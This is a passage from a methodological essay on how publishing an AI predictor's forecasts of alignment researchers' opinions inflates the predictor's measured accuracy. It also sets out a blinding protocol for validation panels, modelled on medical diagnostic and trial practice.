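| Weight on the forecast | A quarter of the panel exposed | Half exposed | Everyone exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.5 points | 19 points | 18 points |
| 0.35 | 18.3 points | 16.5 points | 13 points |
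| 0.5 | 17.5 points | 15 points | 10 points |

Exposure shrinks every forecast's error by the same percentage, so the worst forecasts improve by the most points. With *ew* at 0.2, a 40-point error shrinks by 8 points and a 5-point error by 1. Publishing everyone's forecasts would therefore make good and bad predictors look more alike.

Exposure also raises correlations, which matters for tests like LMCA that report a correlation. A predictor's forecasts might vary as much from question to question as the blind averages do, but have no correlation with them. If *ew* is 0.2 on every question, those forecasts will have a correlation of about 0.24 with the survey results. Under the same conditions, a real correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.65.

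### Experiments that measured the inflation

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this kind of false agreement directly. Crowdworkers labeled 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, with five people on each excerpt. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, and a control group saw none. The models' labels were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4's labels had an F1 of 0.47 when scored against the control group's majority labels. The same labels had an F1 of 0.79 when scored against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. For Llama, the other model tested, F1 went from 0.44 to 0.79.

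Some of the largest gains came on labels where the model had done worst, as the formula would suggest. GPT-4's score on a label about health education rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while the score on its best label stayed at 0.81. The match is rough, because a few low-scoring labels gained little. Schroeder and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may be easier to sway than specialists.

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) did test specialists, but only four. These policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Experts working alone agreed with 44% of the model's topic assignments, and experts who had seen the assignments agreed with 71%. On a simple reading, the experts who saw the assignments accepted about half of those they would otherwise have rejected, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.5. They also worked more than twice as fast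 as experts working alone.

That estimate is fragile because it comes from only four documents, and for each document, one expert worked with suggestions and a different expert worked without them. Agreement rose from 31% to 85% on one document but only from 68% to 71% on another. The experts were also told to check and correct the model's work, which probably makes people more likely to accept it than reading a forecast before a survey does.

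### An unpublished rival can lose unfairly

A rival predictor might forecast 25% and keep its forecast private. The rival would be off by 15 points from the blind average of 40%, and the published predictor by 20, so the rival is better. But the rival would be off by 19 points from the survey result of 44%, and the published predictor by 16, so an evaluator using the survey would wrongly pick the published predictor.

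Modest exposure is enough to reverse this ranking. The two predictors tie when *ew* is 0.125, and the published one ranks higher when *ew* is above that. If half the panel is exposed, the reversal requires a weight of just over 0.25, which is well within the range from the advice experiments.

The direction of the rival's error matters a lot. Had it forecast 55%, it would also have been off by 15 points, but the survey would have moved toward its forecast, reducing its error to 11 points. It would then have stayed more accurate than the published predictor unless *ew* exceeded 0.875. So exposure favors the published predictor and any rival that makes similar mistakes, and puts rivals that make different mistakes at a disadvantage.

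Publishing one AI model's forecasts may well raise other models' scores too. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, more closely than either model's labels matched those of unaided people. If a developer publishes one model's forecasts and then compares several models with a human forecaster, the human's score could fall relative to all of theirs.

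### Repeating the survey with the same forecast

Suppose the developers leave the forecast at 60% and survey the panel again every few months. If researchers keep their changed opinions, and each time a random half of them see the forecast and move 40% of the remaining distance toward it, the error shrinks by a fifth per survey, from 20 percentage points to 16, 12.8 and then 10.2. A chart of these errors would make the predictor look nearly twice as accurate by the end, even though its forecast had not changed.

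This version assumes that people keep moving each time they see the same number. A researcher who has already taken the forecast into account has little reason to move again, unless it reaches her with a new argument or from someone she trusts. The table compares this version with two milder ones. In one, the same twenty researchers see the forecast every time and the others never do. In the other, the forecast reaches half of the remaining researchers before each survey, and each researcher moves only once.

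| Survey | A random half moves each time | The same half moves each time | Each researcher moves once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| First after publication | 16 points | 16 points | 16 points |
| Second | 12.8 points | 13.6 points | 14 points |
| Third | 10.2 points | 12.2 points | 13 points |
| After many surveys | 0 points | 10 points | 12 points |

All three produce a convincing trend over the first few surveys, but only the most extreme ends in perfect agreement. A planner therefore shouldn't assume that repetition alone will eventually make every forecast come true.

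Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, study a similar process in which a system's predictions mix with the data for its next round of training. They call their counterparts to *e* and *w* usage and adherence. When people use many of the predictions and follow them closely, a positive feedback loop can form in which the measured errors shrink toward zero. The table's first column shows a simpler form of the same problem, in which the errors vanish because the data have moved.

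### Retraining on the survey's results

Developers would probably update a predictor that had just missed by 16 points. The simplest way is to publish the last survey's result as the next forecast, so after a result of 44% they publish 44%. What happens next depends on whether the researchers have kept their changed opinions, as in the earlier retraining example.

If they have, the next survey gives 44% again and the developers report zero error, although the forecast is still 4 points above the blind average.

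*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the standard theory to cases like this, where people's reaction depends on their current state as well as on the latest model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an equilibrium in this setting requires performative stability and requires that people have stopped adapting. The panel's average of 44% meets both conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never give a reason to change the model.

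If the researchers instead return to 40% before each survey, the survey results are 44%, 40.8% and 40.2%, and the forecast soon settles at the blind average. Hardt (2026) proves a general version of this in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In his setting, outcomes average α*f*\* + β*h*, where *f*\* is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model and *h* is the model's prediction. For the panel, *f*\* is the blind average, α is 1 − *ew* and β is *ew*. Each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from the blind average by *ew*, which is 0.2 here.

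Hardt's result also holds when researchers' reactions vary in strength between questions or change over time, provided β stays below some limit under 1. But retraining ends exactly at the blind average only because the two weights add up to 1. If researchers instead kept 0.8 of their own judgment and added 0.3 of the forecast, the forecast would settle near 46%.

The worse of the two cases gets the better score, so the difference between them is easy to miss. In the second survey, the developers report an error of zero if opinions have changed for good and 3.2 points if they haven't, even though the forecast of 44% is equally far from the original blind average in both cases. The 3.2-point error is about to lead the developers to correct their mistake, which they would have no reason to do if they saw an error of zero.

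If researchers forget slowly, the forecast can stay wrong for a long time. Suppose 90% of each shift in the panel's average lasts until the next survey. Halving the forecast's distance from 40% then takes more than eight further surveys. When the developers publish 44%, the survey returns about 43.7%, so the reported error is only 0.3 points. If researchers forget faster, so that only half of each shift lasts, the distance falls from 4 points to 2.4 after one survey and 1.4 after two.

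*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on the whole history of deployed models. It counts a sequence of models as stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data people produced while those models were deployed. Like the earlier definitions, this one leaves out the blind judgment, so a long run of forecasts at 44% could meet it.

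A retrained predictor's forecasts can keep differing from researchers' blind judgment even when the researchers start afresh each time. In the earlier yes-or-no example, 40% of researchers said yes without seeing a forecast, and 70% said yes after seeing any forecast of 60% or higher. Developers who first published 60% would therefore publish 70% next and keep publishing it.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describe the same simulation, which had a similar outcome. A recommendation system's positive decisions made users 20% more likely to respond favorably, and its negative decisions made them 20% less likely to. The model started out unbiased, but with repeated retraining it learned to predict these altered responses rather than users' real interest. Its error in measuring that interest grew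 to about 0.2 in one direction for one group and 0.2 in the opposite direction for the other.

### A better score can increase the weight

The calculations above hold *w* fixed, but researchers may trust a predictor more after it does well. If they respond to the reported error of 16 points by raising their weight from 0.4 to 0.5, a similar question with the same true error will have a reported error of 15. The predictor will seem to have improved, so researchers may raise the weight again.

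Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, model this spiral. The property website Zillow publishes an algorithm's estimate of a home's value. Buyers and sellers see the estimate, the sale price moves toward it, and the algorithm then learns from that price. The algorithm's error is measured as the gap between its estimates and sale prices, so the measured error is too small and the algorithm reports too much confidence. People then rely on it more, which narrows the gap further. In their model, if nothing interrupts this process, people eventually rely on the estimate completely, and sale prices match it regardless of what homes would have been worth without it.

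Malik and Manzoor's evidence supports their model's assumptions but, as they acknowledge, does not confirm the spiral. They estimate that raising a home's published estimate by $10,000 raises its expected sale price by about $1,500, a weight of 0.15. They also find that new sales affect the estimates for similar homes nearby. Users who understood this feedback would rely on the estimate less, which in the model reduces the problem without removing it. Alignment researchers are more likely than home sellers to understand it, so a runaway spiral among them seems unlikely, but a modest rise in *w* after a few good scores seems plausible. Malik and Manzoor consider several corrections for the algorithm's overconfidence and conclude that all of them amount to showing the estimate to fewer people.

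### Why an exposed panel looks more certain

A shared forecast also brings the researchers' answers closer to one another. Suppose their blind answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. If those who see the forecast all move 40% of the way toward it, their standard deviation falls to 12, because each keeps only 60% of her distance from the others. With half the panel exposed, the standard deviation over all forty researchers falls to about 17.

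An evaluator who treats the answers as forty separate opinions will calculate a standard error of 2.7 points for the average, compared with 3.2 for a blind panel. If everyone had seen the forecast, the average would be 48% with a standard error of 1.9. The usual 95% interval would run from about 44% to 52%, which excludes the blind average of 40%.

Exposure to the forecast can make the panel less accurate while making it look more certain. Suppose each researcher's blind judgment differs from the best available answer by an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the forecast has an independent error of the same size. The average of forty blind judgments then has a typical error of about 3.2 points. If half of the researchers see the forecast, the typical error rises to 4.8 points, as if the panel had fewer than eighteen independent members. If all of them see it, the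 error rises to 8.2 points, as if the panel had about six. Recruiting more researchers barely helps, because they would all take on the same error from the forecast.

Each exposed researcher still becomes more accurate, with her typical error falling from 20 points to about 14, so she is right to use the forecast if she only wants to improve her own answer. The harm comes from averaging the answers of many researchers who have all used it.

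This result assumes that the blind researchers make separate mistakes, but real researchers have read many of the same papers. If 10 points of each researcher's typical error come from a mistake the whole panel shares, the blind average has a typical error of 10.4 points, compared with 10.1 for a fully exposed panel. Exposure then doesn't reduce accuracy, because the forecast adds some outside information. That benefit would shrink if the predictor had learned the same mistake from the researchers' papers. Either way, the panel would look more certain than it should.

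Schroeder and colleagues also found closer agreement. Without suggestions, the five annotators unanimously chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. Annotators who saw the suggestions unanimously chose 28% to 38% of them, depending on how the interface displayed them. Researchers often take agreement between raters as a sign that labels are reliable. Schroeder and colleagues argue that if all the raters saw the same suggestions, that inference is reasonable only if one is confident that the model's reading is better than the raters' own.

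The annotators with suggestions also felt more confident, although they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group. This could matter for a test like TASTE, which keeps only pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident. If seeing a forecast makes researchers more confident, this filter would keep more exposed verdicts than blind ones.

### Experts who react against the forecast

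When *w* is negative, exposure increases the reported error instead of shrinking it. If half the researchers see the forecast of 60% and move away from it with a weight of −0.4, the survey result is 36% instead of 40%. The reported error rises from 20 points to 24, and the squared error from 0.040 to 0.058.

A better predictor can then lose to a worse one because its forecasts are public. Suppose the published forecast is 55%, a private rival forecast is 22%, and the blind survey result would be 40%. The published forecast is closer to the blind result, with an error of 15 points compared with 18. But the reaction to it pushes the actual survey result down to 37%, so the published forecast is off by 18 points and the private one by 15. If the researchers return to their blind judgments before each survey, retraining still corrects the forecast, but it overshoots first. With an initial forecast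 of 60%, the successive survey results are 36%, 40.8% and 39.8%.

In this model, a forecast of exactly 40% would still look perfect, because researchers above it would move up, those below it would move down, and the shifts would cancel. A reaction in one direction distorts the result more. If half the panel distrusts the developers and marks debate down by 10 points whatever the forecast is, the survey average falls to 35%, and a perfect forecast of the 40% blind average appears to be off by 5 points.

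Economists have found a related problem in central bank forecasts. When staff forecast high inflation, policymakers may raise interest rates to bring it down, which makes the forecast look too high. A standard test of forecasts fits a line to outcomes plotted against forecasts, and the slope should be 1. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) reports that the slope for the US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts was close to 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, negative by the mid-2000s, and later indistinguishable from zero.

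Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that even an ideal forecaster could produce results like these if it was unsure how strongly policymakers would react. They don't claim that this is the whole explanation, and others have taken such results as evidence that forecasters are irrational or would rather err on one side. So an evaluator who finds little relation between forecasts and exposed verdicts should check whether the researchers were reacting against the forecasts before deciding that the predictor has no skill.

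Warnings are the clearest case in which a useful forecast lowers its own measured accuracy. Boeken and colleagues describe a system that flags high-risk cases so that someone can act on them. The action prevents the bad outcome. If developers then retrain the system on these results, it classifies such cases as safe and stops flagging them, so the bad outcomes return.

The same could happen with a panel. A predictor might forecast that most researchers will overlook a certain flaw in a proposal. Researchers who read the forecast look for the flaw and find it, so the forecast appears wrong. After retraining on their verdicts, the predictor forecasts that researchers will notice flaws of this kind, so the next panel gets no warning and overlooks one.

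### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula assumes that exposed researchers have the same blind opinions on average as the rest. But researchers who are enthusiastic about AI tools may be both more likely to read AI forecasts and more optimistic about debate. Suppose the twenty exposed researchers would have averaged 50% and the other twenty 30%. The exposed group is close to the forecast, so it moves only 4 points, and the survey average is 42% instead of 44%. If the skeptics were exposed instead, they would move 12 points and the survey average would be 46%. The reported error could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 18 points with the same *e* and *w*.

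The formula also assumes that everyone who sees the forecast gives it the same weight. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), annotators rated chatbot responses, then saw the problems GPT-4 had found and could revise their ratings. The ratings moved toward GPT-4's and agreement rose overall, but some annotators changed their ratings a lot and one hardly at all. Unequal weights make the formula inaccurate only if they are related to how far people start from the forecast, as with the earlier pair of researchers at 58% and 20%.

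A constant weight also implies that researchers move twice as far toward a forecast that is twice as far away, but some may dismiss a forecast that seems absurd. If researchers ignored every forecast more than 30 points from their own view, very bad forecasts would gain no agreement from being published, and the formula would overstate their gain. The British GPs kept following a risk calculator when it contradicted them, which suggests that a planner shouldn't count on researchers to dismiss such forecasts.

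Sampling noise is a separate problem. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of forty blind researchers would vary by about 3 points depending on who was on the panel, almost as much as the 4-point shift in the example. One survey could therefore give 40% or 48% even if the formula were exactly right. Asking many questions would average out the noise but not the shrinkage, because exposure pulls every result toward the forecast.

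## Keeping a validation panel blind to the forecasts

An evaluator doesn't have to estimate *e* or *w* if the panel answers before the forecasts can reach it. Keeping the forecast file private isn't enough, because anyone who chooses the questions, recruits the panel, settles disagreements or cleans the data can unintentionally tilt the result if they know the forecasts. Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem, and at least one forecasting project has tried to keep a researcher blind to predictions of her own judgments.

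### How medicine handles tests without an answer key

Researchers evaluate a diagnostic test, which they call the index test, by comparing its results with a diagnosis they call the reference standard. For conditions that no single test can diagnose, such as dementia and heart failure, the reference standard is often the verdict of several doctors who have read the patient's records. If those doctors use the index test's result to reach their verdict, researchers are partly comparing the test with itself, and it looks more accurate than it is. Researchers call this incorporation bias. When they evaluate a predictor of expert opinion, the predictor corresponds to the index test and the experts' verdict to the reference standard.

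Reviewers of diagnostic studies routinely check whether the people who interpreted the reference standard knew the index test's result. The checklist in *Accuracy of computer-aided image analysis in the diagnosis of odontogenic cysts* includes this question. In *Systematic review and network meta-analysis of performance of the Sapporo criteria*, the reviewers rated one study at high risk of bias because those people did know the result, and four others as unclear because the reports lacked this information.

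Studies often don't follow the checklists. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used a panel. Only 23 reported withholding the index test from the panel. Another 21 gave the panel all the available information, and 28 didn't report what the panel had seen. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes a related gap in studies of Alzheimer's disease. Some researchers use the diagnosis a patient later receives in ordinary care as the reference standard, and often don't report whether the treating doctor had seen the biomarker under study. An evaluator who scores a predictor against published papers has much the same problem, because they may not know whether the researchers had seen the forecasts before writing.

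The protocol of *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial comparing two kinds of bowel scan, points out that withholding the index test, here the scans, may lead a panel to the wrong diagnosis. This problem is less serious for a predictor of expert opinion, because a forecast of what researchers think is mostly information about the researchers, whereas a scan shows the patient's bowel. If the target is the researchers' blind judgment, withholding the forecast can't make the label wrong.

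The best measurements of what happens without blinding come from clinical trials, where an assessor judges how each patient has fared. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that for yes-or-no outcomes that require judgment, odds ratios were 0.64 times as large when assessors knew which treatment each patient had received, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. At that ratio, if blinded assessors found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, unblinded ones would report a cut of about 49%. Salazar, Moustgaard and Bracchiglione compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials and found that the unblinded ones exaggerated the treatment's effect by about 29% on average.

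However, the same review found almost no difference in analyses that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between trials. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no average effect on reported side effects, even subjective ones. Perhaps assessors hope to see a drug work but have no similar hopes about its side effects, but this is a guess.

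The measured bias is smaller for diagnostic tests themselves. When the people interpreting the reference standard knew the test's result, evaluations reported diagnostic odds ratios about 1.3 times as high as when they didn't, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.9. A test that correctly classifies 80% of both the sick and the healthy would then appear to classify about 82% of each group correctly, or 85% at the top of the interval.

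None of these figures can be applied directly to alignment researchers, who may have no stake in whether a predictor succeeds. But they suggest that the risk of bias is greatest where the verdict depends on judgment, as it does for every question about superhuman debate. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct such bias once it has entered a trial. People evaluating a predictor have some options that trialists lack, but preventing the bias is still safer.

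### Fixing the questions and sealing the forecasts

The evaluator should start with a pool of questions that people write, edit and test on outsiders before anyone runs the predictor. If the developers see the forecasts first, they may drop a question because the forecast looks silly, or reword it until the forecast makes sense. Testing the wording early also matters because if a question changes after the predictor has answered it, the forecast is for a different question.

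*Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes the closest precedent for the next steps. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking factual claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters predicted how likely she would think each claim was to be true after about 45 minutes of research. She then had six hours to research the claims, drew them with a random number generator, and got through eight.

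The forecasters didn't know which claims would be drawn, so they had a reason to work on all of them. Drawing questions at random after an AI predictor's forecasts are in similarly keeps its developers from giving the chosen questions extra effort. If they knew which hundred questions would count, they might run the predictor fifty times on each and average the results, which they would never do in ordinary use. The draw also saves the panel time, because a predictor can answer a thousand questions and its score on a random hundred is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the rest. The project used Google's random number generator and suggested a public randomness beacon for larger versions. A beacon publishes random numbers at fixed times, so outsiders can check that nobody repeated the draw until they liked the result.

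The developers seal the forecasts before the draw. They can do this without giving the forecasts to anyone by using a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a forecast from 60% to 61% gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. The developers publish the string somewhere they can't later edit. Once the panel's answers are locked, the developers release the file, and anyone can run the function on it and check that the strings match.

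Publishing a hash of the forecast can reveal it if the file contains only a whole percentage, because a panelist could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The developers can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and releasing that string with the forecast.

A seal proves that a forecast existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but a team could seal forecasts from five versions of its predictor and later open only the most accurate. The evaluator should therefore require a public list of everything sealed for the test, with the official entry named in advance. The sealed file should also contain the forecasts of any rival predictors, the model version and prompt, the scoring rule, and the rules for excluding answers.

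Team members who have read the forecasts can still talk about them after the file is sealed. As few people as possible should therefore be able to read the forecasts, and no one who can should recruit panelists, answer their questions or run their discussions. An outside custodian could hold the file, which would also let the team score its predictor without any of its staff having seen the output.

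### Recruiting the panel

Some busy experts won't reply to an invitation. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 314 academics to forecast the results of a behavioral experiment, and 208 gave complete answers. At that rate, an evaluator who wants sixty alignment researchers should invite about 91, which is a lot in a field where Berg and colleagues' survey reached about 125.

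DellaVigna and Pope also found that averaging five experts' forecasts was much more accurate than relying on one. They compared forecasts with actual experimental results, whereas a validation panel estimates what the field thinks. If researchers' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 9 points for an average of five researchers and 5 points for an average of sixteen. Five would be too few to tell a good forecast from a mediocre one on a single question.

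A screening form should cover which predictors candidates have used or read about, on what topics, and whether they have supplied ratings to train one. It should also cover whether they work for the developer or have discussed the test with someone who does. The form must not mention the forecasts, because a question such as "Have you seen the prediction that most researchers favor debate?" would reveal a forecast to every candidate who reads it.

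Excluding everyone with any exposure could do more harm than the exposure. In the earlier example, where enthusiasts for AI tools averaged 50% and the rest of the panel 30%, dropping the enthusiasts would give a blind average of 30% for a field whose true average is 40%. It is better to exclude people only from questions whose forecasts they have been exposed to, record the number of exclusions per question, and compare the remaining panel with the original one on age, employer and general views about AI risk.

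### Rules for AI tools

A complete ban on AI tools would stop panelists from asking a chatbot related to the predictor, but it is hard to enforce. In the ICML trial, more than a fifth of the reviewers under a ban on language models said they had used one anyway.

A narrower rule may work better. Before locking her answer, a panelist may not ask any model about the question, the arguments for and against it, or the papers it depends on. She may use a model to correct her grammar. The rule should also mention search engines, because many now put a model's summary above the results. She should report what she used for each answer. Her pay should not depend on what she reports, because a panelist who would lose money by admitting to a chatbot query probably won't admit to it.

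The evaluator can reduce the temptation by supplying a packet of readings for each question. Whoever compiles the packet will influence the answers, so they should finish it before anyone runs the predictor. A packet also changes the target slightly, from what researchers think to what they think after reading those papers, so the predictor should receive the same packet.

The evaluator should keep answers from panelists who report asking a model, but label them. The predictor can then be scored with and without those answers. If the two scores differ, the evaluator can't tell from the labels alone whether the model swayed those panelists or whether people who consult models hold different views anyway.

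### Answering alone, then discussing

Each panelist should lock in an answer before talking to any other panelist. Of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, 24 reported that the doctors first assessed the patients individually, and 46 didn't report whether they had. About three times as many studies used a joint meeting to reach the diagnosis as combined the doctors' individual verdicts. Bertens and colleagues note that members' influence on one another in a meeting can help or harm, and that nobody has established which procedure is better.

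When a panel tests a predictor, discussion can spread a leaked forecast. If one of four panelists has seen the forecast, a quarter of the answers they give before discussion are exposed to it. After an hour of discussion, all four panelists' answers may be exposed, and the three who never saw the forecast won't know.

Discussion can still be worth the risk because it catches misreadings, but the moderator has a lot of influence over it. Suppose two panelists have answered 30% and 70%, and the moderator knows that the forecast is 65%. She might ask the first panelist to explain her answer without questioning the second. Moderators and any outside expert who breaks ties should know as little about the forecasts as the panelists do. Bertens and colleagues found that only 29 of the 81 studies they reviewed reported how disagreements were handled, and they advise deciding on a procedure at the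 start.

The choice of what to discuss also must not depend on the forecasts. A rule such as "discuss the ten questions with the widest spread of first answers" uses only the panel's own data. Choosing answers for discussion because they differ most from a model's, as the LMCA team did when rechecking some ratings, would favor the model.

Trial researchers usually hide which treatment participants received from assessors, but they don't always explain how. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 52 trials, of which 44 reported blinded assessors. In 18 trials, an assessor or clinician rated the main outcome. All 18 reported that these assessors were blind, but five didn't report how the blinding was maintained. A validation report should name the people who could read the forecasts and explain what kept those people apart from the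 panel.

### Opening and scoring

The evaluator should finish cleaning the data before opening the forecast file. Some answers will be unusable because a panelist typed 4 instead of 40 or clearly misread the question. An evaluator who knows that the forecast was 60% may be more likely to dismiss a 4 as a typing error than a 64.

The evaluator should record each panelist's first answer and her answer after discussion separately, and score the predictor against both. Suppose its average error is 14 points against the first answers and 11 against the revised ones. If the discussion was blind, the improvement is probably real, because panelists corrected slips and the label became less noisy. The same improvement would be suspect if the moderator had seen the forecasts.

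Panelists can also answer a third time after seeing the forecast, a method medical researchers call staged unblinding. Two of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed used it, and the METRIC trial's planners considered it but judged it impractical at their scale. With an online questionnaire, it would take each panelist a minute or two per question. If the error falls 3 points to 8 when measured against these third answers, that drop doesn't count toward the predictor's skill.

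The evaluator also needs to know how consistent each panelist's answers are over time. Van Nostrand spent three more hours on each of two claims. For the other six, she reread her notes a week later and gave new ratings, and the organizers judged her highly consistent. A validation panel could answer a few questions again after some weeks, before anyone opens the forecasts. If panelists' answers differ by 8 points on average between the two occasions, no predictor can be expected to match individual panelists much more closely than that.

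In 2013, Bertens and colleagues found that 83% of the studies they reviewed left out information that another team would need to repeat the panel's procedure, and that reporting hadn't improved over time. *STARD 2015*, a list of 30 items that every report of a diagnostic study should include, is one attempt to fix this kind of problem. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, one item is whether the people reading the tests were blinded, and reports of diagnostic studies in general have become more complete since the first version of the list. Tests of predictors have no such list yet.

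### Checking that the panel stayed blind

After the panelists have locked their last answers, the evaluator can check whether they stayed blind by asking them to guess the forecasts. It is hard to say how well a blind panelist should do, because a good predictor's forecasts will be close to what researchers think, and a panelist who knows her colleagues will guess well without having seen the forecasts. Comparing her guesses with random numbers between 0 and 100 would therefore make it look as if a good predictor's forecasts had leaked.

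A coin flip can provide a fair test of whether panelists stayed blind to the forecasts. The developers run two versions of the predictor on every question, and the custodian flips a coin for each question to decide which version's forecast goes into the file that the team can read. Only the custodian sees the other forecast. After the final lock, panelists see both numbers and pick the one they think the team had. Knowing the field doesn't help them guess, because the choice was random, so a blind panelist will be right half the time. The custodian has sealed both sets of forecasts, so the evaluator can still score each version on every question.

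Suppose 48 panelists make ten such guesses each, spread over 75 questions, and a tenth of them have seen the team's file. Those panelists will be right every time and the others half the time, for an overall rate of 55%. If all 480 guesses were independent, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and 55% would be fairly clear evidence of a leak. But blind panelists may all prefer the same number on a given question, and if they always agreed, the standard error would be 5.8 points. To account for this agreement, the evaluator can simulate the coin flips many times and count how often the panel would have done as well by luck. The test can reveal a widespread leak, but it may well miss a small one.

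It also can't detect a panelist who asked a related chatbot, since the chatbot's answer may resemble both versions equally, so the notes on AI use have to cover that case. Answers that move closer to the forecast as the survey goes on may also be a sign that a leak is spreading through the panel. This check works best if each panelist gets the questions in random order on assigned dates. Otherwise, late answers may differ only because busy people answer late.

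### When to publish the forecasts

Embargoing the forecasts until the answers are locked is the simplest policy, and usually the best one for a single test. Its main weakness is that it gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts. A handful of people can probably keep a file to themselves for four weeks, but over a year somebody will mention a forecast in a talk, or the developers will release a product based on the same model.

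If people need the forecasts right away, the developers can publish most of them and hold back a random sample for the blind test. Because the sample is random, its score also applies to the published forecasts, as predictions of what researchers would have thought without seeing them. The selection needs to be random because the predictor will look worse than it is if developers hold back the forecasts they are least sure of, and better if they publish the controversial ones first.

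Published forecasts can still affect answers to held-back questions. A researcher who reads that her colleagues are expected to trust debate can guess the same predictor's forecasts for closely related methods. Publishing or holding back the forecasts for related questions as a group reduces this problem, but researchers can still learn that a predictor's forecasts are generally optimistic and adjust all their answers.

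A reserve panel is a group of experts who agree to avoid the forecasts after everyone else has seen them. It can answer a question again if someone discovers a leak, or test the next version of the predictor. A lottery should assign people to it, since those who would volunteer to avoid forecasts for months may not follow the field closely anyway. Even then, the members who read the most will be the most likely to come across a forecast, so the reserve will gradually become less typical. Keeping the avoidance period short reduces this problem.

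Developers could also publish the predictor's arguments and withhold its numbers. Van Nostrand's organizers tried this by giving her the forecasters' sources and models, with all predictions and general opinions removed, before she judged a claim. For the claim that Britain's laws favored industry more than those of continental Europe, she saw one forecaster's description of how the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had strengthened merchants, but not the forecaster's comment that the claim seemed "more likely to be true than not".

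But that history supports the claim, and anyone reading it can tell which way the forecaster leaned. The organizers acknowledge in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* that the comments could have created a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The group of experienced forecasters matched her verdicts about as well as someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens. Her own three-minute estimates at the start did far worse, about as badly as someone who gives it 5%. Nobody can say how much of the group's match came from the comments. She changed none of her verdicts when she saw the forecasts, but by then she had read the evidence behind them and done her own research. The organizers considered rerunning the experiment without the comments, on questions with known answers, to see how much difference the comments made.

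*Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* considers going further, with an evaluator who starts from everything the forecasters wrote and decides whether to look for more. This may produce good verdicts efficiently, but it would make agreement between forecasters and evaluator nearly useless as a test.

All these policies delay the release of useful forecasts. If the predictor forecasts that most experts would spot a fatal flaw in a plan that a company is about to carry out, that forecast should not stay sealed. The protocol should name someone outside the team who can release a forecast in an emergency. The question then leaves the blind test, and the report should list it, because a team that can release any forecast it likes can also remove any question it expects to do badly on.

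Experts are also a limited resource, because a panelist who has read a forecast can no longer give a blind judgment on that question, and her answers to related questions are doubtful. She can still answer new questions on other topics. Good questions unlike the ones she has seen will probably run out first, because only so many matter to people planning how to supervise advanced AI.

### Views the panel and the predictor share

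Blinding doesn't remove opinions that the panel and the predictor took from the same papers and forum posts. The predictor can match the panel and share its mistakes, just as physicists who believed in the aether agreed with one another and were wrong.

*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a simulation of the same problem in medicine. When researchers used an imperfect reference standard to compare the sensitivity and specificity of two tests, the bias in the difference was usually limited. The bias was strong when one test tended to make the same errors as the reference standard and the other made unrelated ones.

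In an invented example, the panel's majority is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One predictor has learned the field's opinions. It repeats all 20 of the panel's mistakes and agrees with the panel on 70 of the other questions, so it matches the panel 90 times and is right 70 times. Another predictor reasons more independently and is right about 85 questions, including 17 that the panel got wrong, but it matches the panel 71 times. A blind test would correctly rank the first as the better forecaster of the panel's opinions, but a developer who used that ranking to find the system that is right more often would pick the wrong one.

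Two additions to the protocol help show how much the predictor's forecasts match the panel's judgments because both have read the same work. The evaluator can score a baseline that only repeats the majority position in published papers and posts. If the predictor does no better, it may have learned what the field has written but little about how researchers reason. The evaluator can also include questions about unpublished proposals, which neither the panel nor the predictor can have read about. Agreement on these questions can't come from reading the same opinions of the proposal, though it could still come from shared habits of thought.

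### A schedule for 60 experts and 100 questions

The schedule below combines an embargo, held-back questions and a reserve panel. It starts with 200 questions in 40 groups of five related questions. A lottery picks 20 groups for the test, of which 15 go to a main panel of 48 experts and 5 to a reserve panel of 12. Each expert answers 25 questions, so the main panel gives 1,200 answers, or 16 for each of its 75 questions. The reserve panel gives 300 answers, or 12 for each of its 25 questions.

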